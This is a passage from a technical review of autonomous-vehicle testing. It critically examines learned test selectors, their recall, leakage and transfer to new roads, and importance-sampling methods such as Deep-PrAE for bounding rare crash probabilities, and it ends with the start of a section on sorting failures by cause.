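In 2025 the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST) held a competition for such selectors. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools with a selector that picked each test with a probability of one half. The comparison used all 36 suites in the SensoDat dataset, which contain 32,580 lane-keeping tests. Each tool received 80% of a suite's tests with their verdicts, which it could use for training, and selected from the remaining 20%.

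The winner, ITS4SDC, had an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.38 for random selection. It also needed 65 seconds of simulation for each failure found, while random selection needed 156.

*An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) describes ITS4SDC, which treats a road as a sequence because the order of its parts can decide the outcome of a test. Averages over the whole road lose that order. For example, a car gets round a sharp bend just after the start because it is still slow, but may leave the road at the same bend after a long straight. ITS4SDC takes 197 points along the centre line and calculates the length of each segment between them and its change of direction from the previous segment. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, reads this sequence forwards and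 backwards. Reading it backwards helps because the car slows down for bends ahead.

### How many failures the tools missed

The competition measured precision, simulation time per failure, the number of tests selected, the tools' own running time and the variety of the selected roads. It did not measure recall. A tool that selected only one test would have had perfect precision if that test failed.

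The published averages allow a rough estimate of recall. The 20% used for evaluation contained about 181 tests per suite. Birchler and colleagues recorded failures in 39% of tests in SensoDat as a whole, which would be about 70 of the 181. ITS4SDC selected 67.8 tests on average, and at a precision of 0.80 about 55 of them failed. Its recall was about 55 out of 70, or 78%. The last two columns below are estimates made this way.

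| Selector | Tests selected | Precision | Estimated recall | Estimated failures among skipped tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 67.8 | 0.80 | 78% | 14% |
| Graph Selector | 72.3 | 0.54 | 55% | 29% |
| Random | 88.2 | 0.38 | 48% | 40% |
| DETOUR | 68.4 | 0.47 | 45% | 34% |
| CertiFail | 47.7 | 0.52 | 35% | 34% |
| DRVN Tool | 14.0 | 0.74 | 15% | 36% |

The estimates are imprecise because they multiply averages over suites with different sizes and failure rates. Two checks suggest that they are roughly right. The estimated recall of random selection is 48%, close to the expected 50%. For ITS4SDC, the figures that Güllü and colleagues report on their own data imply that it found about 80% of the failing tests. Their reported recall of 0.90 is the share of passing tests that it recognized, because they treat "pass" as the positive class.

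DRVN had the second-best precision but missed about 85% of the failures. DRVN could still suit a team with time for only 14 simulations, since about ten of them would reveal a failure.

Recording the skipped tests as passes, though, would seriously understate the failure rate. The true rate in an average suite was about 39%, but counting every skipped test as a pass would lower the reported rate to 30% with ITS4SDC and 6% with DRVN. More than a third of the tests that DRVN skipped would have failed, almost the same share as in the whole suite, so a skip by DRVN is very weak evidence that a test would pass.

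Even at constant recall, the chance that a skipped test would have failed depends on the proportion of failing tests in the pool. SDC-Scissor's developers tried one classifier on several pools of tests. In a pool where about 6% of the tests failed, it found 80% of the failures, and 10 of the 559 tests it skipped would have failed (1.8%). In a pool where 72% failed, it found 85% of the failures, but 48 of the 129 tests it skipped would have failed (37%).

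The failures a classifier misses are also likely to be atypical, because it skips failing tests that resemble those that passed. They tend to be on roads that look easy, and may point to weaknesses that nobody expected.

A team can estimate how many failures it is missing by running a random sample of the skipped tests. If 100 of them all pass, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the skipped tests would fail, by the same calculation as for miles without a crash. To lower that limit to 1%, the team needs 299 tests that all pass. Any estimate of the ADS's failure probability should use these sampled verdicts, not the classifier's predictions.

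### Instance space analysis

SDC-Scissor's developers chose its features using their own judgement. *Instance space analysis* instead chooses features by how well they separate passing from failing tests, and plots each test as a point on a two-dimensional map. Researchers first developed it for optimization problems, and Neelofar and Aleti (2022) applied it to driving tests in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*.

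The method first discards features that have little correlation with the verdict. It then groups similar features, using 1 − |ρ| as the distance between two features with correlation ρ. Finally, it tries every combination of one feature from each group and keeps the combination that random forests can use to predict the verdicts best.

The last step finds the map. If F contains the chosen features of all tests and Y their verdicts, the method looks for the coordinates Z = AF that minimize

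‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖²

The matrix A turns each test's features into two coordinates, from which B and C estimate the features and the verdict, respectively. The first term is large if the map loses information about the features, and the second if it loses information about the verdicts. In a good map, failing tests lie towards one side and each feature rises or falls steadily across the map, so an engineer can see which feature values are associated with failure.

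Neelofar and Aleti used 28,946 simulated tests of Baidu's Apollo driving system among other vehicles and pedestrians. The method reduced 61 features to ten. On the map, hard braking by the test vehicle often coincided with failure when the traffic light was green or there was no light, but not when it was red. They attribute this difference to the traffic behind the vehicle, which is already slowing at a red light but moving fast otherwise.

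They also used the map to measure coverage. They divided the area that the existing tests occupied by the area that tests could occupy, given the range of each feature and the correlations between features. Gaps in the map show a team where to add tests. Like any coverage figure, this one depends on the chosen features.

Finally, they trained classifiers on the chosen features. These predicted verdicts significantly better than classifiers that used randomly chosen features.

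### Features that exist only after the run

*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to lane-keeping tests from SensoDat. The method selected five of 19 road features and five of 181 features from the car's sensors. The selected road features were length, the area enclosed by the curves, and the maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the angles. Three of the selected sensor features described steering. The other two were the car's maximum altitude, which rises slightly when the car tilts in a fast turn, and the variation in how often its stability control activated.

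They trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the tests and scored them on the rest. The table gives F1 for failing tests.

| Model | Sensor features | Road features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.783 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| Neural network | 0.783 | 0.885 | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.870 | 0.905 |
| Decision tree | 0.689 | 0.849 | 0.899 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.725 | 0.771 | 0.848 |

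Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that combining the two types of feature lets testers predict verdicts without running the tests. But the sensor features, such as how much a car steers or tilts, can only be obtained by running the test. They define these features as data available "only during or after test case execution", and by the time the features exist, the simulator has already produced the verdict.

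Machine learning researchers call this *leakage*, meaning that the classifier receives information it would not have in real use. Here the information may even include signs of the failure itself, since a car sliding out of its lane steers and tilts differently. The relevant result for choosing tests in advance is the F1 of 0.889 with road features alone, not 0.936.

A classifier could still use sensor data during a simulation to stop it early once the verdict was clear, which would save some simulation time. A team could also use sensor data from an older software version to predict how a new version will do on the same road. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues tested neither use, because their sensor data and verdicts came from the same runs.

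### A balanced sample

The second concern is how they chose the tests. Half of their 6,122 tests failed, compared with 39% of the tests in SensoDat. They explain that failing tests are rarer, so they took all of them and an equal number of passing ones. This doesn't fit the published dataset, which has 12,654 failing tests, about four times the number in their sample.

Balancing leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged if the selected tests are otherwise typical, but it raises precision when failures are normally the rarer verdict. With road features, the random forest had a precision of 0.911 and a recall of 0.869. In a balanced sample, this implies a false-positive rate of about 8.5%. The expected precision then depends on the suite:

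| Tests that fail | Expected precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 1% | 9% |

The correction is small for SensoDat, but it would be much larger for a mature driving system that fails 1% of its tests. About ten of every eleven tests flagged by the classifier would then pass, although running only the flagged tests would still find failures about nine times as fast as random testing.

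Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues say their study is limited by its choice of features, the lack of weather and traffic, the random split between training and test data, and the use of default model settings. They also say that a different driving program or simulator could change the results. They do not list the timing of the sensor features or the balanced sample as limits.

### New roads

A random 80/20 split trains and tests the classifier on the same kind of roads. Test teams often change how they generate roads, so training on roads from one source and testing on roads from another is a harder and more useful evaluation.

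Güllü and colleagues trained and tested the ITS4SDC classifier on 10,000 roads from Frenetic, a program that evolves difficult roads, and it reached an accuracy of 0.87. When they repeated the procedure on 3,559 other Frenetic roads with the same driver settings, accuracy was 0.63, the same as a program that always predicted a pass would have scored. Their figures imply that the classifier found only about 40% of the failing tests in the second dataset.

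They suggest that the model may have overfitted the first dataset, or that the second was too small. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on all 10,000 roads also had an accuracy of 0.63 on the second dataset. The numbers of passing and failing tests show that the second dataset is the newer one from the SDC-Scissor study, made after an update to BeamNG broke compatibility with older tests. The two datasets may therefore come from different versions of the simulator. Flaky verdicts could also have contributed.

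The later SDC-Scissor version reports that, after more than 700 combinations of model settings, the best average F1 over passing and failing tests was about 60%. It concludes that features known before a run can predict verdicts only up to a limit. The scores match the class shares in the newer dataset, on which ITS4SDC also failed. But ITS4SDC did much better on the other dataset using only the shape of the road, so the limit may be specific to the newer one.

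The competition results are more encouraging. The test suites came from Frenetic, an extension of it called FreneticV, and AmbieGen, which also tries to make its roads differ from each other. ITS4SDC's precision was at least 0.69 in every suite. It started up in 0.3 seconds on average, which is too short to train an LSTM, so its developers must have trained it beforehand. If they trained it on the Frenetic roads they describe, the model transferred well to AmbieGen. The organizers did not give participants the benchmark, but SensoDat was already public, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new roads would be.

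In their lane-keeping experiment, Neelofar and Aleti trained classifiers on 1,294 roads from Frenetic and tested them on 514 from a different generator, AmbieGen. They describe the classifiers' precision, recall and F1 as high. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues mixed roads from all three generators before splitting them into training and test sets, so their scores do not show how a classifier would perform on roads from a generator absent from its training data.

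The relationship between a road feature and test failure can even reverse between datasets. SDC-Scissor's developers assumed that longer roads were more dangerous because they gave the car more chances to fail, and in their small comparison the car did fail more often on the longest roads than on random ones. In the 2026 study, the car failed more often on shorter roads, with a correlation of −0.71 between length and failure. A classifier that had learned either pattern would make systematic errors on the other dataset.

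### New driving software

Test selection would be most valuable after a software update, when a team wants to repeat a large suite quickly. But the classifier would then have been trained on the old software's test results. None of these studies tested a classifier on successive versions of one driving system. SDC-Scissor's developers planned to, but neither of their two driving programs had an earlier version available.

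They did test whether classifiers trained on one driver work for another. The moderate BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI drove the same roads. BeamNG.AI failed 45% of the tests and Driver.AI failed 19%, so their verdicts must have differed on at least a quarter of the roads. Classifiers trained on BeamNG.AI's verdicts were 44% to 56% accurate for Driver.AI, and those trained on Driver.AI's verdicts were 35% to 45% accurate for BeamNG.AI. Predicting a pass for every road would have been more accurate in both cases. Logistic regression trained on both drivers together reached 60% accuracy.

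An update usually changes less than replacing the whole driving program does, so these results are probably too pessimistic for a minor release. Changing a single setting can still matter a great deal, though. BeamNG.AI failed 26% of tests when set to drive cautiously and 96% when set to drive recklessly. The roads in those two datasets may have differed, but a classifier trained on the cautious driver would clearly have missed many of the reckless driver's failures.

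Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues write that developers need to retrain or update their classifiers after a change to the driving software or simulator. Güllü and colleagues add that the training data should come from the vehicle under test, because a vehicle's tyres, suspension and stability control affect which bends it can take. They did not test how sensitive ITS4SDC is to the driver's aggressiveness.

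Retraining the classifier after a software update requires new pass/fail results. If a team runs only the tests that the old classifier flags, it will mostly recheck known weaknesses. The update can also introduce failures on roads that the old software handled well, and the old classifier has learned to skip tests on those roads. Running a random sample of the skipped tests can reveal these failures. If the update caused 2% of the skipped tests to fail, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

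## Estimating failure probability with a learned failure boundary

A random sample of skipped tests can show how often an ADS fails, unless failures are so rare that the sample contains none. A classifier trained on test results can estimate which conditions lead to failure. Testers can then run most of their tests under those conditions and correct mathematically for the oversampling. The corrected result estimates the probability of failure in ordinary traffic, but it can be badly wrong if the classifier's training data contains no examples of one of the ways the vehicle fails.

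### Searching along the edge of failure

The conditions in which the ADS fails make up its *failure set*, which a classifier can approximate. With two parameters, such as the gap and the closing speed in a cut-in, the set is an area on a plane, and with 15 it is a region of a 15-dimensional space. Tests near the edge of the set help locate the boundary, while tests deep inside the set or far outside it add little because the classifier already predicts their results correctly. *Adaptive sampling* uses the results so far to choose each new batch of tests.

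Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, published an early method of this kind. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, the dissertation that contains the article, explains how it scores a possible new test:

score = σᵍ × dᵛ

Here σ measures how much the results of the nearest completed tests differ, and d is the average distance to those tests. The exponents g and v set the relative weight of σ and d. If all the nearest tests passed, σ is zero and so is the score. If some passed and others failed, a boundary probably runs between them, and a large d means its position is still uncertain.

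On an artificial problem with three parameters and 3,000 tests, 12.2% of the tests chosen this way were close to a boundary, compared with 3.5% of tests spread evenly over the space. The main case study used a simulated underwater vehicle and had 18 parameters. Mullins collected about 850,000 valid runs with evenly spread tests and 883,000 with an adaptive version that gives more weight to influential parameters, though even this many tests are sparse in 18 dimensions. The adaptive version produced more of the rare outcomes, but its pairs of tests on opposite sides of a boundary were only about 10% closer together than those from the evenly spread tests.

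The share of failures in such a test set does not measure how often the vehicle would fail in service, because the search is designed to find unusual conditions. To estimate the probability of failure, the tester also needs to know how often each condition occurs.

### From a boundary to a probability

Let X be the conditions in one encounter, such as one cut-in, and let p describe how often ordinary traffic produces each combination of conditions. If S is the failure set, the failure probability is

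μ = P(X ∈ S) = Eₚ[1(X ∈ S)]

The indicator 1(X ∈ S) is 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it doesn't. Eₚ is the average over naturally occurring conditions, so μ is the share of ordinary encounters that end in failure.

The simplest method, Monte Carlo, draws n encounters from p, simulates them and counts the failures. Its relative standard error is about 1/√(nμ), where nμ is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If μ is 0.00001, that means 10 million simulations. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI models, gives a number of the same order of magnitude for this probability. At ten seconds each, 10 million simulations would take one computer more than three years. A tester who could run only 100,000 would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

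*Importance sampling* draws tests from a different distribution, q, which produces dangerous conditions more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how common its conditions really are:

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ L(Xᵢ) × 1(Xᵢ ∈ S), where L(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight L is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap below 15 metres, and the tester uses such cut-ins in half of all tests. They are then 500 times as common in the tests as in traffic, so each failure among them counts as 1/500 of a failure. If 50 of 10,000 tests fail, all of them with short gaps, the estimated failure probability is 50 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 0.00001. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million tests to produce 50 failures.

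In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used adaptive importance sampling to test an entire driving system, including its deep-learning perception. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) uses importance sampling to estimate the rate of adverse events for commercial planning software, and combines low- and high-fidelity simulators to reduce computation.

### When the sampler misses a failure region

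The method depends on q covering every important part of the failure set. Suppose an ADS fails in two kinds of cut-in. In region A, a car cuts in extremely close, and these failures have a probability of 0.00001 per cut-in. In region B, a motorcycle cuts in at a moderate distance and the ADS reacts too late, and these failures have a probability of 0.00004 per cut-in. The true failure probability is therefore 0.00005 per cut-in.

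The early tests happen to include failures only from region A, so the tester builds a sampler that puts half of its tests there and none in region B. If conditions within region A are all equally likely under both distributions, each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. After 1,000 tests, about 500 have failed, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, a fifth of the true value.

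The results show no sign of a problem. The calculated standard error is about 3% of the estimate, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.0000094 to 0.0000106. More tests would narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong.

In practice, a sampler often has a tiny chance of reaching the other region. If one test in 10 million lands in region B, a failure there has a weight of 0.00004 / 0.0000001 = 400. A single such failure among 1,000 tests would raise the estimate to 0.4, but the chance of getting one is only 0.01%. The estimate is correct when averaged over endless repetitions of the experiment, but almost every individual experiment gives 0.00001. The true standard error is about 80 times the failure probability, and the tester can't see it because it comes almost entirely from failures that are missing from the data.

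*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even in a very simple case. Failure occurs when a single normally distributed quantity is very high or very low, but the sampler concentrates on the high side. With high probability, the estimate settles near the probability of failure on the high side alone, while the error calculated from the data remains modest.

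Common adaptive methods can also miss a failure region. The *cross-entropy method* starts with a less rare event, fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples, draws new samples from it and repeats with a stricter definition of danger. In a two-parameter example with two failure regions, Arief and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution, which covered only one of them. The resulting estimate of the failure probability was about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was below 5% for most settings.

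*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, five stages that each have a probability of 0.1 give an overall probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. In the same experiment, this method underestimated the failure probability by 30% to 40%. It can go wrong if the samples that survive the early stages all lead to the same kind of failure.

The problem remained in later work. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes an example with three failure regions, in which a sampler that rarely produced extreme values missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper proposes using a distribution with heavier tails, which produces points far from its centre more often. This makes the search more likely to find a distant region, but doesn't guarantee it.

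*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes evaluations that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the rates are valid. Evaluations need to report a standard error, but in the example above it would have made a very poor estimate look precise.

### How Deep-PrAE replaces the estimate with an upper bound

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), avoids this problem by estimating the probability of a larger set that contains every failure. The estimate may be too high, but under the method's assumptions, a missed failure region cannot make it too low.

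The tester first runs a batch of simulations using any method that produces enough failures, such as the cross-entropy method. These runs don't have to represent ordinary traffic. The tester labels each run 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass, then trains a neural network to predict the label from the run's conditions.

An ordinary classifier could still label a failing condition as safe. To rule this out, Deep-PrAE assumes that the failure set is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if the ADS fails under some conditions, it also fails whenever every parameter is at least as extreme. For example, if the ADS crashes when a car cuts in 10 metres ahead with a closing speed of 12 metres per second, then under this assumption it must also crash at 8 metres and 14 metres per second.

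The same assumption also means that each passed test shows all milder conditions to be safe. If the ADS handles a gap of 30 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it will handle any gap of at least 30 metres at any closing speed up to 10 metres per second. On a plot of closing speed against shortness of gap, these conditions form a rectangle with the passed test at one corner. The tester can treat the whole area covered by the rectangles of all passed tests as safe.

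**Making an outer approximation.** Deep-PrAE adjusts the network's threshold until every condition that the network labels safe lies inside the rectangles. The remaining conditions form the *outer approximation*, which contains the whole failure set, so the classifier's recall for failures is 100%. The outer approximation usually also contains some safe conditions, which are false alarms.

This protects the tester even if no failure from region B appears in the first batch. Every test in region B fails, and under the shape assumption, the rectangle of a passed test elsewhere cannot cover any part of region B. Region B therefore remains in the outer approximation.

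**Finding the dominating points.** The next step is to find out where the outer approximation comes closest to ordinary traffic. If the conditions have a normal distribution with mean λ and covariance matrix Σ, the most likely point in the set is the one that minimizes

(x − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − λ)

This is the squared distance from average conditions, adjusted for how much the parameters vary and how they are correlated. The most likely point is the first *dominating point*. The algorithm draws a plane through it, removes the part of the set on the far side and searches the rest for the next most likely point. It repeats these steps until nothing is left. In the cut-in example, one dominating point might combine a very short gap with a moderate closing speed, while another might combine a moderate gap with a very high closing speed.

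The network uses units that output either zero or a linear function of their input, so the boundary of the learned set consists of flat pieces. A standard optimization program can search this boundary exhaustively for dominating points, whereas random search might miss some.

**Calculating the bound.** Deep-PrAE places a normal distribution at each dominating point and draws samples equally from all of them. It then applies the importance sampling formula, but counts a sample whenever it lies in the outer approximation S̄, whether or not the ADS would really fail there:

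upper bound = (1/n) × Σ L(Xᵢ) × 1(Xᵢ ∈ S̄)

The network alone determines whether a sample lies in S̄, so the tester can draw as many samples as needed without running driving simulations. A similar procedure with an inner approximation, which contains only conditions that must lead to failure, gives a lower bound on the failure probability.

The rectangles could serve as the outer approximation without a neural network, but their combined edge is a staircase with many corners. In a car-following experiment, this simpler version had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for Deep-PrAE. Finding them took four times as long, and the relative error was three times as high.

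### Experiments

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, extended the first paper and reported four experiments.

| Experiment | Parameters | Deep-PrAE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failure regions | 2 | Upper and lower bounds always contained the true value | Single-distribution cross-entropy about 50% too low, splitting 30–40% too low |
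| Failure in every direction beyond a fixed distance | 5 | Valid upper bounds | Cross-entropy too low, even with 75 distributions |
| Random walk that crosses a limit | 10 | Upper bounds up to 2.5 times the true value | Monte Carlo had a 15% relative error after 1 million samples |
| Car following | 15 | Consistent upper and lower bounds, true value unknown | Single-distribution cross-entropy and splitting probably too low |

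One failure probability in the two-region experiment was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, far too small for any road test to measure. Deep-PrAE took its first-stage samples from the cross-entropy sampler that had found only one region, but its bounds were still valid. This is the most direct evidence that the method can recover from a poor first batch of samples.

The car-following experiment is the only one about driving. A simulated human driver changes acceleration every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 random values. The car behind follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference between their speeds. The simulation counts a crash if the gap becomes negative. Monte Carlo produced no crashes in the 10,000 runs allowed. Arief and colleagues write that Deep-PrAE would need 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, to assess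 with a relative error of around 1% whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸. They estimate that Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months.

This result is much weaker evidence than the artificial examples, because nobody knows the true crash probability. Arief and colleagues infer that the estimates from splitting and from cross-entropy with one distribution were too low because two other estimates were higher, but those could also be too low. The vehicle was also far simpler than an ADS. In the settings they illustrate, its maximum braking was 2 or 4 metres per second squared, well below the roughly 8 that a car can reach on a dry road.

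### What the certificate guarantees

Arief and colleagues call their guarantee a *relaxed efficiency certificate*. For a chosen tolerance ε and risk δ, it requires that

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε) × μ) ≤ δ

If the true failure probability is 0.00005, the tolerance is 10% and the risk is 5%, the result would fall below 0.000045 in at most 5% of experiments. The certificate does not limit how far the result may exceed the true value.

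Efficiency here means the number of samples a method needs. For Monte Carlo, this number grows in proportion to 1/μ, so a failure 1,000 times rarer needs 1,000 times as many samples. For a certified method, it grows only with a power of log(1/μ). These growth rates don't give the exact number for a particular vehicle, but V / (δε²) samples are enough, where V is the variance of one weighted sample divided by the square of its mean. If V is 1, the tolerance and risk above require 2,000 samples. By the same formula, Monte Carlo would need about 200 million for a failure probability of 0.00001. The tester has to estimate V from the samples.

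The shape assumption is the hardest to defend for a real ADS. Suppose that a vehicle brakes hard and avoids a crash when a car cuts in 10 metres ahead, but at 15 metres it tries to change lanes and hits a third car. The method would wrongly count the 15-metre case as safe because the vehicle passed at 10 metres. The upper bound could then be too low, as an ordinary estimate can be. Arief and colleagues checked the assumption for car following by plotting pairs of the first five parameters while holding the others constant. The plots looked consistent with the assumption, but they can't confirm the shape of a 15-dimensional set.

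A flaky simulator can cause the same error, because a test may pass in its only run and its rectangle will then exclude conditions that can cause a crash. *A Computationally Efficient, Machine Learning-Based Approach to Identify Failure Cases* (2021), in which the simulation company Applied Intuition describes its own learned search, says that such methods work best when results are well-behaved and fully deterministic.

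**The traffic model** also has to be correct, because p determines every weight. If failures begin 4.26 standard deviations above average conditions, a normal distribution gives them a probability of 0.00001. If the standard deviation in real traffic is 10% larger than the model assumes, the probability is about 0.00005. The estimate is then about five times too low, not counting any errors in the road data used to fit the model. The certificate doesn't cover errors in the traffic model or differences between the simulator and the road.

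The theory also requires a *light-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of a value falls very quickly as the value becomes more extreme. Normal distributions qualify, but sudden emergency braking may be more common than any normal distribution fitted to everyday driving would predict. Arief and colleagues suggest fitting a mixture of many normal distributions but leave this for future work.

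A certified failure probability applies to one version of the software in one set of conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that statistical models of failure often assume a constant failure rate and independent events, and that software updates or a changing environment can break these assumptions. Tests passed before an update no longer prove that their rectangles are safe.

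### How loose the bound becomes

A weak classifier makes the bound looser but not invalid. In the extreme case, the first batch contains no passed tests, so there are no rectangles and the outer approximation is the whole space. The upper bound is then 100%, which is correct but useless.

A better classifier needs enough capacity and data. In the five-parameter experiment, networks with more hidden units gave tighter bounds, but going from 10 to 20 units also raised the number of dominating points from 49 to 153. In the random-walk experiment, using 17,500 of 30,000 samples for the first stage made the bound tighter. Arief and colleagues expect that moving many more samples to the first stage would eventually worsen the result, because too few would be left to calculate the bound accurately.

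The larger obstacle is the number of parameters. Arief and colleagues also proved a limit on how many safe conditions the outer approximation can include. One term in this limit represents the gaps between first-stage tests. It shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of first-stage tests and d is the number of parameters. Halving this term takes about 4 times as many tests with two parameters, but about 33,000 times as many with 15. The limit describes the worst case, and the bounds in the experiments were much tighter. But a description of city traffic could easily need more than 15 parameters, and no experiment shows how loose the bound would be with that many.

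Reliable learned models of rare events in many dimensions are still difficult to build, according to *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026).

A loose bound is also little help in comparing two vehicles. If the upper bound is 0.00010 for vehicle 1 and 0.00012 for vehicle 2, either could be safer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives up the bound and introduces Deep IS, which estimates the failure probability directly. Deep IS treats the network's failure set as approximately correct, finds the dominating points and counts actual failures in the final sample.

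Deep IS needed 43 times fewer samples than Monte Carlo to reach a relative error of 10%, and it was more than 600 times as efficient in a test of a traffic-sign classifier. But it has no certificate, so if the network misses a failure region, the estimate can again be too low without warning. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also recommends combining learned models with sampling to correct their bias. This combination corrects errors near the known boundary more reliably than it finds unsampled failure regions.

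### Bounds without the shape assumption

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the failure set. The classifier is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The algorithm chooses most new tests where the prediction is close to 0.5 or the uncertainty is high, and a few at random. It then encloses the predicted failures in a simple shape and concentrates its sampling there.

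The protection comes from a *defensive mixture*. A share α of the final tests comes from the predicted failure region, and the rest from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1 / (1 − α), so with α = 0.5 a failure never counts as more than two. The enormous hidden weight of 400 in the earlier example is impossible. With N tests and a confidence of 1 − β, the bound is

μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

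Z̄ is the importance sampling estimate, and V here is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the tests may have missed.

Suppose a tester uses this method to run 100,000 tests on the ADS with regions A and B, with α = 0.5, and the classifier has learned only region A. The 50,000 ordinary tests would contain two failures from region B on average, but there is a 14% chance that they contain none. In that case, the estimate is still 0.00001, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.00018, well above the true value of 0.00005.

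The protection requires many tests when failures are very rare. With α = 0.5, the last term alone means that certifying a probability below 0.00001 takes about 1.7 million tests even if none fail, while ordinary sampling with no failures would take 300,000. According to the two formulas, importance sampling gives the tighter bound only when an ordinary sample of the same size would contain roughly 100 failures or more. The protected method removes Deep-PrAE's least plausible assumption, but loses the large reduction in tests that made Deep-PrAE attractive for probabilities such as 10⁻⁸.

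Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a model of adaptive cruise control, in which one car must brake to avoid hitting another. They calculated a supposedly safe set of starting conditions by assuming that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then ran the simulations with braking of only 3. Their bound approached the true failure probability faster than the standard bound as the number of tests grew. The cars were moving points with simple physics, so the experiment supports the statistics but doesn't show that the method works on a full ADS.

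*SCARCE* also learns the shape of rare failures from data and calculates a one-sided bound that remains valid even if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. It studies failures of AI models, such as image classifiers and language models, and doesn't test vehicles.

### Rare failures of a commercial planner

Results from simple driving models may not carry over to commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) compared the Intelligent Driver Model with the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The simulations had another vehicle cut in front of the truck and added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary Monte Carlo runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs. By the same calculation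 as for miles without a crash, those 2,000 runs show with 95% confidence only that the planner's crash probability under this noise is below about 0.15%.

Two learned search methods did find crashes. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to choose harmful position errors, caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but it tended to find variations on a single pattern. The other method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of each batch, caused a crash in only 3.1% of its runs, but the crashes were more varied and the errors that caused them were much more likely under the noise model. Despite the lower crash rate, its crashes are more useful for estimating a failure probability, because a sampler based on only one pattern can miss the others.

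Both methods choose errors that are likely to cause a crash, so neither percentage is a crash probability for the truck. Warner and colleagues also assumed the distribution of the truck's sensor errors instead of measuring it. They used a normal distribution that widens with distance and treated it as the worst performance that would still meet a sensor's specification. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This requires that smaller position errors never cause a crash that larger ones would avoid. That assumption is close to the shape assumption in Deep-PrAE and just as hard to check for a complex planner.

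## Sorting failures into categories

After a search makes a truck planner crash in simulation, engineers still have to work out why each crash happened. Large test programmes produce more failures than people can study one by one, so teams first sort them by probable cause and pass each group to the engineers who maintain the suspected part of the system. Engineers call this *triage*, and a classifier can do it using vehicle logs or written reports.

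### What a failure category is

Failure categories group failures by cause, usually according to which part of the automated driving system (ADS) went wrong. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, uses six such categories. Localization works out where the vehicle is, perception detects what is around it, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path and speed, and control carries out the plan through the steering, brakes and accelerator. The sixth, "system", covers hardware and software problems. A seventh category covers causes outside the ADS, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre.

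A *symptom* is an observed behavior, such as hard braking on an empty road. Symptoms are easy to sort, but they don't identify what to repair. The car may have braked because its perception system detected an object that wasn't there, because its software predicted that a parked car would pull out, or because the brakes are faulty.

A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes a weakness, such as low sun or heavy rain. Some schemes include both triggering conditions and system components as categories. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Boggs and colleagues that had one category for perception and another for the environment and other road users, with weather and poor lane markings in the second. If an ADS stops detecting a faded lane marking in the rain, the failure fits both categories, so the published share of failures in each depends on which one the researchers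 chose.

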